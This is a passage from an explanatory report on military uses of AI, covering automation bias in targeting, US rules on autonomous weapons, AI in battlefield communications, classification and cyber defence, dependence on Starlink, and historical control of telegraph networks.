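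Those 200 correct answers may be a problem. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A better version of Maven would make fewer mistakes, but its users might catch a smaller share of them.

### Patriot, Aegis and the Vincennes

Air defence crews have worked with automated recommendations for decades, and some of their mistakes have killed people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the soldiers believed they were firing in self-defence. In April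 another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy jet.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both failed, and the army's established practice was to use the automated settings by default. Having a human in the loop did not help the crew that shot down the Tornado, because their main source of information was the computer that had made the mistake.

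The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea, but the navy uses its automation differently. A ship's captain can set rules in advance for which kinds of approaching object the system may engage automatically, and leave the rest to the crew. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the two systems and concludes that a service's training, doctrine and certification can create or reduce automation bias, even when the technology is the same. This fits the West Point result, though two services with different missions are a weak basis for a general rule.

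Aegis was also involved in a much deadlier error in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and her co-authors write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. According to a Stanley Center article, however, Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter.

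The navy's inquiry supports a narrower version of the first account. The system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. A crew can misread correct data if the display makes them hard to read. *Machine Failing* (2024) partly blames both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents on how the military bought and developed the software.

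### The case for the software

The Vincennes is a good reason not to assume that people decide well when left to their own judgment. Researchers call the opposite of automation bias "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when there is evidence that it is more reliable. Staffs without AI also rely on summaries that somebody else wrote, and they get tired. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 paper in which the US government claimed that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This is plausible, but the government was defending its freedom to build such weapons.

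Software may also show a commander more than a human staff could. The army reserve officer who wrote the American University essay led a team that compared designs for an AI-assisted headquarters in three scenarios based on a Chinese blockade, missile strikes and a landing on Taiwan. The best design kept people in the loop and had AI agents revise the plan continuously, so commanders always had options to choose from. He expects the staff to spend the time they save on "what if" questions. The team tested its designs with several AI models, so the results don't establish how a tired staff would use them. He also warns that many untrained users treat a model as a substitute for critical thinking.

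Both sides can therefore cite deaths as evidence, but a list of accidents won't settle the dispute because it leaves out the cases where a person or a machine caught the other's error.

### A test that would settle it

How often officers reject recommendations could be a misleading statistic, because two officers can reject about the same number when only one of them improves the list. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, the error rate that +972's sources gave for Lavender. One officer rejects 50 of the wrong targets and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 905 targets she approves, 5.5 percent are wrong. Another officer rejects 100 targets more or less at random, 10 of them wrong and 90 right. Of the 900 he approves, 10 percent are still wrong.

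In general, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *r* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The share of approved targets that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)].

If *c* equals *r*, this reduces to *e*, the software's own error rate. The reviewer has then added nothing except a signature.

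To measure *c* and *r*, an armed force could give trained targeting staffs a set of old cases for which investigators now know the truth. It would randomly assign some staffs to use the software and others to work without it, under the same deadlines. It would plant errors in the recommendations, including some that a fresh photograph would expose, and vary the time allowed for each case. It would count the wrong targets each group approved and the right ones it missed.

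The software's defenders would be right if the assisted staffs approved fewer wrong targets without missing more of the right ones. The critics would be right if those staffs accepted planted errors and finished with a worse list than the staffs working alone. The software could also make decisions more accurate on average but lead the campaign to hit more wrong targets. If it cut the error rate from 10 to 5 percent but raised the number of approved targets from 100 to 1,000, the number of wrong targets would rise from 10 to 50.

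Kahn and her co-authors say that evidence on how militaries interact with AI is still limited. The Pentagon is well placed to run a trial of this, since it has the staffs, the software and years of past targets.

### Rules written for weapons

The main US rule, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government said in 2018 that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can vary between weapons, situations and even the functions of a single weapon. Human judgment in this sense does not require manual control. As the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains, a commander can meet the requirement by assessing an area and deciding to deploy a weapon there, after which the weapon may operate autonomously.

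The directive does impose some demanding conditions. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand, and testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve the autonomous weapons the directive covers before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

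If an officer fires a guided missile at a truck because Maven recommended it, these conditions cover the missile but not Maven, which isn't a weapon. The rule depends on the officer having chosen the target, and automation bias makes that doubtful. The officer still has to obey the law of war, but the directive doesn't require anyone to test whether she could have noticed a mistake.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Gallego. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) raised the concern that a quick revision could shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

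Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report to it. The annual defence authorisation act sets military policy, and since its 2024 edition it has required the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive. The 2025 act added a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration, according to AGORA's summary of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These reporting duties help Congress follow what the Pentagon does with autonomous weapons, but they don't require a person to decide anything or cover software that only recommends targets.

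A draft of the 2027 act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, would go further. It would require that people can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records the data and logic behind its selection of targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which covers any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department uses, apart from listed exemptions (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). That wording would probably include Maven.

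It is less clear how much the draft would restrict such software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would cover Maven directly. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the same ban covers the application of lethal force. Under that wording, a lawyer could argue that Maven is exempt because a person applies the force, using a missile. NOTUS also notes that the draft doesn't explain in detail what human judgment would look like. A system could have a stop button and keep excellent records even if its users approve everything in 20 seconds.

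The draft is not yet law. A motion to bring it to the Senate floor failed on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It received 50 votes, with 46 against, but needed 60. The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to update its own policy and let it decide most of the details.

A separate bipartisan bill addresses recommendations more directly. For its first five years, it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The reviewer would then have something to compare with the screen, which the Patriot crew did not. The bill would not have helped that crew, however, since it exempts missile defence, presumably because there is so little time to respond to an incoming missile.

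Requiring a non-AI source might not have saved the school at Minab either, because a commander could have cited the faulty database entry, which people had maintained.

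## What does AI do in military communications, and what is lost when it fails?

An officer who wants to check a recommended target needs a second source, such as a recent photograph or a report from the patrol nearest the target. Either would reach her over a network that armed forces are starting to let AI run in part.

Military networks are less orderly than a phone company's. Soldiers, vehicles and drones carry different kinds of radio, and a message may hop through several of them before it reaches a command post, as *SDN-enabled Tactical Ad Hoc Networks* (2018) describes. Satellites cover the longer distances. The use of AI is most advanced in defending these networks against intruders, and the Pentagon has just ordered a pilot in which AI assigns classification levels to documents. The public evidence for AI in radio and routing is mostly research papers, though armed forces seldom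 disclose what their radios can do.

### Choosing frequencies and routes

An enemy jams a radio by transmitting noise on its frequency. The traditional defence is a fixed method, such as hopping between frequencies in a secret pattern whatever the jammer does. According to *Game-theoretic Learning Anti-jamming Approaches in Wireless Networks* (2022), armed forces use such methods widely, but these take up a lot of the radio spectrum. Adaptive radios listen for jamming and switch frequencies to avoid it. Learning radios, the newest idea, try to predict what the jammer will do next.

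If an enemy jams three of ten channels at a time, a radio that hops between them at random gets through 70 percent of the time. If the jammer sweeps the channels in order, a learning radio can work out the order and get through almost every time. But if the jammer picks three new channels at random for each transmission, the learning radio has no pattern to learn and gets through only 70 percent of the time. Radios can also pool what they hear to locate the jamming. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Tactical Wireless Networks* (2020) noted that researchers had not adequately studied this method against an unpredictable jammer.

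Software also has to choose a path for each message, which conventional programs already do. In an "intent-based" network, an officer would state a need, such as calls for fire arriving within two seconds, and software would configure the network to meet it. *Software-Defined Multi-domain Tactical Networks* (2020) reported that researchers had not fully investigated the AI this requires for battlefield networks. *White paper* (2026), a perspective on moving civilian research into defence, still lists predictable delivery times over moving radios of different types as an open engineering problem. *A Communication-Centric 6G-LLM Architecture for Scalable Tactical Autonomous Defense Vehicle Networks* (Khurshid, Javaid and Saeed, 2026) proposes building language models into the networks of autonomous military vehicles, but this is a research design.

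The most ambitious proposal is an AI manager that would find a communications link for every user, from a truck driver to a four-star headquarters. Paul Chlebo, an Army civilian, suggested it in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, and acknowledged that nobody had built one. He also warned that losing control of such a manager could cut off every user at once.

### Deciding what to send first

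With voice radio, a signaller decided which messages were urgent and knew at once if nobody answered. Digital radios carry too many messages for a person to sort. Fielded systems therefore rank them by fixed rules, according to Judd, Lorke and colleagues in *Upping the IQ of Army's Digital Communications*. For example, a rule might always put enemy locations ahead of friendly ones, even when a unit most needs to know where its neighbours are.

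Judd's team, from Australia's defence science agency and the US Army Research Laboratory, wanted software that would change the ranking with the situation. They tested this on position reports in an experiment around 2018. Under a fixed rule, every soldier and vehicle reported its position every 30 seconds, or sooner if it had moved 200 metres. Under the changing rules, the interval depended on whether a unit was moving, on foot or in contact with the enemy. For each unit, the researchers measured how far its picture of the others' positions was from their true positions.

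Compared with the fixed rule, the changing rules gave one platoon a more accurate picture in every phase, but gave the other a less accurate picture during the advance and the assault and a much better one during the pursuit. During the advance, two sensible rules interacted badly. Moving units reported after every 200 metres, while stationary units reported only every ten minutes to save capacity. A vehicle that stopped 199 metres after its last report therefore appeared 199 metres from its true position on everyone's map for ten minutes. The fixed rule would have corrected the error within 30 seconds.

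People wrote these rules by hand. The researchers hoped that machine learning would find better combinations, but software can only search for the best rules if somebody has defined "best". Rules with a low average error, for instance, could still result in one unit shelling a friendly platoon by mistake. The team planned field trials for 2020 and 2021 and knew of no deployed system that worked this way.

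Another way to save capacity is to send less. *White paper* describes "semantic communication", in which a radio transmits only what the receiver needs to reconstruct the meaning. A drone might send "one probable launcher" and a grid reference instead of its video. The drone's software then selects which details to send, and the analyst can't check the video herself.

### Translating and summarising

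The chatbots on GenAI.mil can already translate and summarise unclassified text. Live translation between soldiers in the field is closer to a proposal. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) lists it among the tools that could help teams of people and machines.

Armed forces don't appear to have published any test of how often AI translation tools lose or change the meaning of an order. If a tool translated "be prepared to fire" as "fire", an allied battery would have no reason to suspect an error, because the translation would still read fluently.

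### Deciding who may read what

In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg gave the Air Force 180 days, until early April 2027, to start a small deployment of a set of AI-aided tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). The under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee the pilot, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, the first rulings on how secret a piece of information is. Until now, the Pentagon has reserved these rulings for designated officials. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the rollout in late November.

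An Air Force notice in August said the existing process had outdated programs, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If AI classified that backlog with 99 percent accuracy, it would get about 1.4 million pages wrong, which might still be fewer than people would. But people's mistakes are more likely to be scattered, while software that misapplies one rule may repeat the error on every page where the rule applies.

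A classification label that is too low can expose a plan to the enemy, while one that is too high can keep a warning from an allied battery, which won't know the warning existed. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both kinds of mistake but might also make them happen faster. He added that an adversary can piece together a secret from many individually harmless released facts, so a tool that judges each document separately could miss the danger. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use.

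The Pentagon also plans to let companies train models on classified data, which until now their models could only read, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. This would make access harder to control because once a model has learned what is in a file, secrecy depends not only on who can open the file but also on who can question the model and how it answers. The department intends to try the method on unclassified data first.

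### Defending the network

Army Cyber Command's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, uses a system's design and intelligence about threats to decide which weaknesses to watch. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that the prototype had an 87 percent success rate at detecting malicious activity, and that in August 2025 the command was expanding it into a 12-month pilot in production. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that by October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the rate at roughly 90 percent.

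Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate, and the base-rate problem applies here as it does to launchers. Suppose a network has a million events a day and 100 of them are hostile. A detector that catches 90 percent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An analyst can dismiss the false alarms, but an agent that blocked every flagged event would cut off about 10,000 legitimate connections, some of which might be carrying orders.

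The Army is moving towards AI agents that carry out tasks themselves. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen people, to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. In October the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The agents practise in an isolated test environment before people let them work on the Army's part of the live Pentagon network. Some agents are therefore already working on that network, but the public statements don't establish that a complete team is.

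MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Eubank said none of the agents had yet strayed and "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". He added that each machine team checks in with its human team daily. A daily check is not the same as approving each action, so he may be using "in the loop" more loosely than usual. Army Cyber Command plans to relax the agents' limits gradually.

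A separate pilot, Project Griffin, is meant to detect attacks and respond before a person can. Its agents would change firewall settings and patch software. The Army asked for an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, which is worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. Eubank said the Army still has to decide whether people are ready to let an agent take action. The undo function would help reverse a mistaken firewall change, but any orders the change had blocked would still arrive late.

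### Why a missing message is hard to notice

Somebody who sees a wrong map or target list might question it, but nobody can question a message that never arrives. Suppose a strike is planned on a suspected launcher, and a patrol reports that people are loading timber onto it. Software could delay the report until after the strike, drop it as a duplicate, rank it below routine fuel requests or shorten it to "truck active". The patrol would see that its message had been sent, and headquarters would see nothing unusual.

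Engineers have good remedies for some of these faults. If the sender numbers its messages, the recipient can see when one is missing. A time stamp reveals a delay, and an acknowledgement confirms that the message arrived. A digital signature shows whether anyone altered the message on the way.

These remedies work poorly against software that has permission to filter and rewrite messages. If a summarising tool leaves out the timber, it can still number and sign the summary correctly, and the summary will pass every technical check. A fault in communications can also stop people from checking other systems. An analyst who doubts a target list can ask the patrol what it sees, but her question and the patrol's answer may pass through the same faulty software.

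### One caveat, four summaries

Suppose the patrol writes that the truck is probably a launcher, but that people are loading timber onto it. The company, battalion, brigade and division headquarters each use AI to summarise what the level below sent. If each summary keeps the caveat about the timber 95 percent of the time, and each loss is independent of the others, the chance that it survives all four is

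0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

In about 19 of every 100 such cases, the division commander reads about a probable launcher without the caveat about timber. If each of *n* summaries keeps the caveat with probability *k*, it reaches the commander with probability *k*ⁿ. For 95 percent of caveats to get through four summaries, each summary would have to keep a caveat 98.7 percent of the time.

The 81 percent figure assumes that each tool keeps 95 percent of caveats and that the tools' omissions are independent. If the four tools tend to drop the same kinds of caveat, those kept in the first summary will usually be kept in the rest, and more than 81 percent will reach the commander. But each summary may be shorter than the last, with less room for caveats. If the four levels kept them 98, 95, 90 and 85 percent of the time, only 71 percent would reach the commander. Human staff officers leave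 things out too, and a fair comparison would need officers and AI tools to summarise the same reports.

The commander is better off if the original travels with the summary, or if software makes a single summary directly from it.

| What the commander receives | Chance that he sees the caveat |
|---|---|
| The fourth summary in a row | 81% |
| The fourth summary with the original attached, which he reads half the time | 91% |
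| One summary made directly from the original | 95% |
| The original alone, which he reads in full | 100% |

Forwarding original reports uses up transmission capacity. Over a slow radio link of 2,400 bits per second, a 2,000-word report takes about 40 seconds to send and a 100-word summary takes two. At 200 reports an hour, the originals would need more than two hours of transmission for every hour of reporting, plus the time the commander needs to read them. A safeguard that uses less capacity would be a short field for caveats that every level must copy word for word. Fifteen words would take less than a second to send.

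### Starlink: one network with one owner

Many armed forces use Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The following events are evidence of dependence on a network. They were not AI failures, but AI that runs over such a network would lose its connection in the same way.

Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, which makes it hard for an enemy to destroy, but a software fault can still stop the whole service. On 24 July 2025, Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a failure in the internal software that runs its core network. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front.

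Another global Starlink outage, in August 2025, left two dozen US Navy drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* reports that the network had also struggled in a test that April, when several boats used it at once. The Pentagon's chief information officer responded that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems", but the boats in the August test evidently had no other link that could take over in time.

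The owner can also restrict the service deliberately. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. In 2024 a US congressman complained that SpaceX might be withholding service from American personnel in Taiwan, which the company disputed. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that since early 2026 the commercial service in Ukraine has had a speed cap so low that the military can use it only for fixed purposes such as communication between troops.

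For fast drones, Ukraine relies on Starshield, a more heavily encrypted version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection at speed, without warning. Three days later, President Volodymyr Zelensky said a cap of 161 kilometres an hour was still in force, according to Kyiv Independent's *'Planned operation' — Zelensky confirms Ukraine's Starlink access not fully restored*. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could then fly at only half their previous speed. Such a drone would need about 75 minutes instead of 37 to reach a target 200 kilometres away, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to shoot it down. Interceptor drones had little chance against Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly at over 400 kilometres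 an hour.

Accounts conflict over who ordered the cap. Mint reports that Musk did. Sources told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Musk said that the US government controls Starshield and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits. Trump denied making the decision (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It*), and the White House called the problem a "technical malfunction" (Babel, *Zelensky*).

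Zelensky said Ukraine tested that last explanation by sending vehicles with its terminals into the European Union, where the terminals worked above the speed at which they failed in Ukraine. If he described the test correctly, the terminals were not at fault and the limit depended on location. This makes a deliberate setting more likely, but it doesn't identify who chose it.

It is also unclear when the October cap ended. Zelensky said on 23 October that it remained, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says speed restrictions remain on Starlink and its military version, Starshield* (2026), while The Vanguard USA cites reports that SpaceX's service was back to normal by 24 October. Ukrainian units reported the same cap again from 10 November. SpaceX said the reports were false and nothing had changed, according to Altman's *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet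 With Putin* (2026).

UNN's *SpaceX denied changes following reports of a new Starshield outage for Ukraine* (2026) reports a Ukrainian official's statement that the share of missions failing because of the limits rose from 10 percent on the first day to 50 percent on the second and 100 percent on the third. The 100 percent figure can't describe all drone missions, because Mint reports that slower drones still hit Russian vehicles. Pilots told Mint that they now often need more drones for each target because they lose many more to broken connections and Russian fire.

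Allied governments noticed Ukraine's Starlink outage. One complaint in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) was that "we naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it". *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that by December, NATO members wanted their own alternatives. Armies normally plan several layers of communication in case one fails. Ukraine's short-range drones mostly use ordinary radio or a fibre-optic cable, but Ukraine has no equal substitute for Starshield at longer ranges. Although it is developing its own satellite system, its officials acknowledge that this won't come close to replacing SpaceX's.

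## How do empires and great powers use these systems to rule at a distance?

A state that commands distant forces needs a network to send orders and receive reports, and the network's owner can often read, delay or stop other people's messages too. The speed limit on Ukraine's Starshield terminals is a recent example of this old problem.

The Canadian scholar Harold Innis thought that the materials people write on help to shape their empires. In his 1948 Oxford lectures, later published as *Empire and Communications*, he contrasted durable materials such as stone and clay, which help an authority to last, with light ones such as papyrus and paper, which help it to govern a wide area. His history ends with the printing press. The telegraph helped empires govern at a distance more than paper had, because orders no longer had to travel by ship.

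### Britain's telegraph cables

Before 1907, all telegrams between continents went through cables on the seabed, and most of the cables were British. *Radio Versus Cable*, a chapter based on Headrick's book *The Invisible Weapon*, reports that British firms owned 56.2 percent of the world's network in 1908, American firms 19.5 percent and French firms 9.4 percent. Britain's military advantage was larger than its share of the cables suggests, because many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies. The main British group also controlled the Danish company that ran the land lines across Russia to China.

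Ministers in London could now instruct a distant governor or general within hours, and some officials disliked the result. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* reports that Edmund Hammond, who headed the Foreign Office's staff from 1854 to 1873, complained that the telegraph put everyone in a hurry and led officials to answer quickly on matters that needed more thought. Sir Horace Rumbold, the ambassador in Vienna, deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation" of diplomats who had once acted for themselves. AI may likewise shorten the time for thought in a modern headquarters and give a distant commander enough detail to make decisions that officers on the spot used to make.

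Britain could also read, censor or ban foreign telegrams, and it first did so during the Boer War of 1899–1902 in South Africa. The historian Heidi Tworek writes in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019) that this censorship made French and German officials fear for their own messages. German officials became convinced that Britain was using the cables to spy on their country and turn neutral states against it. Their belief relied partly on assumptions about the cables' owners, but it led the German Colonial Office to invest heavily in a wireless network for the colonies.

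On 5 August 1914, within hours of entering the First World War, Britain cut five German cables that ran under the English Channel. Engelsberg Ideas' *Undersea cables and the vulnerability of American power* explains that Germany then had to contact the outside world by radio, which its enemies could intercept, or over cables that British intelligence officers monitored. As a result, British codebreakers were able to read the offer of a military alliance that the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, sent to Mexico in 1917. It travelled over an American cable that the United States let Germany use for diplomatic messages, on a route that passed through Britain. The offer's publication helped to bring the United States into the war.

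GoCertify's *War and 'Censorship'*, a popular account, reports that Britain's wartime interception system employed 580 censors, who read 50,000 messages a day, or about 86 each. Even if these figures are rough, Britain could not read more telegrams without hiring more censors.

### Storing a population's phone calls

A state that wanted to know what a whole population was saying used to need informers to listen and clerks to read their reports, and it had to choose in advance whom to watch. Cheap storage now lets a state record everyone and choose later whom to investigate. AI can do most of the listening by turning speech into text, translating it, searching it for a name and summarising a year of one person's calls.

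In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had been adding millions of recordings a day since 2022. AURDIP's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a repost of The Guardian's article, describes a meeting in late 2021 at which the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a plan to give the unit a segregated area within Azure.

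The system could intercept "a million calls an hour" and held as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. If an average call lasted three minutes, 50,000 people would have to listen at once to keep up. At 64 kilobits a second, a standard rate for digital telephone lines, 8,000 terabytes would hold about 280 million hours of audio, or more than 50 hours for each of the roughly five million Palestinians in the two territories. Some of the data may not have been audio, however.

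The army used AI to analyse the recordings, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. ScheerPost's *Microsoft helping Israel spy on millions of Palestinians since 2021* (2025) cites an earlier +972 investigation into another of the unit's projects, a ChatGPT-like tool trained on intercepted calls and text messages to understand colloquial Arabic. It is unclear whether the unit ever used that tool on the calls in Azure.

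Sources told reporters that Unit 8200 used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza. The military also used them to blackmail people, detain them or justify killings afterwards, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). A complete archive makes blackmail and after-the-fact justification much easier, because an officer can pick a person first and then look for something incriminating.

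Searching the archive for unknown suspects would run into the base-rate problem. Suppose 20,000 of five million people are fighters, and software flags 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 19,000 fighters and about 50,000 other people, so only 28 percent of the alerts would be right. Each false alert would be a person whom the army may detain or bomb, whereas many false alerts from a detector that looks for launchers are rocks and lorries.

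Microsoft's account changed during 2025. In May it said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The same report said the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In August Microsoft told The Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to BHRRC's *Media response*. The company then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations, and said its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025).

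On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes him as saying that the review had found evidence supporting elements of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

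The Israeli army had denied in August that Microsoft was working with it to store or process data, which is hard to reconcile with what Smith said the review found. The army did not reply to Davies and Abraham (2025), who reported in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If the unit did move the data, Microsoft ended only its own part in the surveillance.

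The withdrawal was also partial. Amnesty International points out that Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other products, including some for military purposes. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) describes a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses. Microsoft had a rule against mass surveillance all along, but it says it did not know what its customer planned to store, and it began the review that led to the cut-off only after journalists published the details.

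The US military can use purchased data to watch people without intercepting their calls. The Brennan Center reports that it buys large commercial data sets, which include Americans' personal information, without judicial oversight. AI can combine locations, social media posts and other records to reconstruct where people go and whom they meet. This practice was part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude to spy on Americans, particularly through purchased data, and the Pentagon refused.

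### Why allies accept dependence

Microsoft could withdraw its service from the Israeli military because it owned the servers. A state that supplies its allies with intelligence or command software has similar power over them.

The United States once depended on Britain for transatlantic cable capacity. In April 1917, days before the United States entered the war, British officials showed the Americans a study of how much capacity Britain could spare. With major repairs, it came to about 3.9 megabytes a week in each direction, according to War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*. That is about the size of one photograph from a modern phone. The supply was also vulnerable, as a German submarine had cut several cables near Gibraltar and the Azores in February.

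Headrick calls the early French and German attempts to lay c networks rivalling Britain's hopeless, because cables cost too much and British ships could cut them in wartime. Britain had no such lead in radio. After the First World War, the US Navy and General Electric pushed Marconi, the British radio company, out of the American market. France had few cables and invested heavily in radio to bypass Britain's. By 1923 American long-distance radio stations had a combined power of 3,400 kilowatts and French stations had 3,150, while those of the whole British Empire had 700.

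Countries that used radio to avoid relying on British cables made their messages less secure, however, because outsiders could listen in. For this reason, Britain kept even barely used cables in service between the wars, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year. In the Second World War its cable messages to the United States and the rest of the empire stayed secret, while codebreakers regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic. An ally that replaces an American AI platform with its own should also consider security, because its system might be easier to hack, even if Washington could no longer switch it off.

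Ukraine had no adequate replacement for American intelligence in March 2025. On 5 March, a few days after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused its intelligence support. The United States also suspended Ukraine's access to the commercial satellite images it had been providing. It agreed to resume support on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Around this time, Russian forces retook much of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, but their offensive had started before the pause, so the timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the losses.

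The pause affected information, which an AI platform needs as much as it needs software. Suppose an ally owns the computers that run its targeting platform, but half of the data comes from American satellites. If the United States stops the feeds, the map still works, but half of its data becomes more outdated every hour. The ally can tell that a feed has stopped, but it would have more trouble noticing if the supplier held back selected items. A supplier can also read what its customers send, as American intelligence did through the Swiss cipher-machine company Crypto AG.

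NATO members know these risks, and their military headquarters still chose a version of Maven. One reason is the cost of building an alternative. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and its companion system, which is nearly a quarter of the annual defence budget of a country that spends $10 billion. A small army would need a smaller system, but writing and testing software costs much the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 people use it. Quality is another reason, because a new product would lack Maven's years of military use.

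Interoperability, the ability of different forces to work together, may be the most important reason. If each of NATO's 32 members had its own platform and connected it separately to every other, the alliance would need 496 connections (32 × 31 ÷ 2). One shared platform would need only 32, but so would separate platforms that all used one data format. Interoperability is therefore a good argument for a common standard but a much weaker one for a common supplier. A single supplier is quicker to arrange, though, because 32 governments may take years to agree on a standard.

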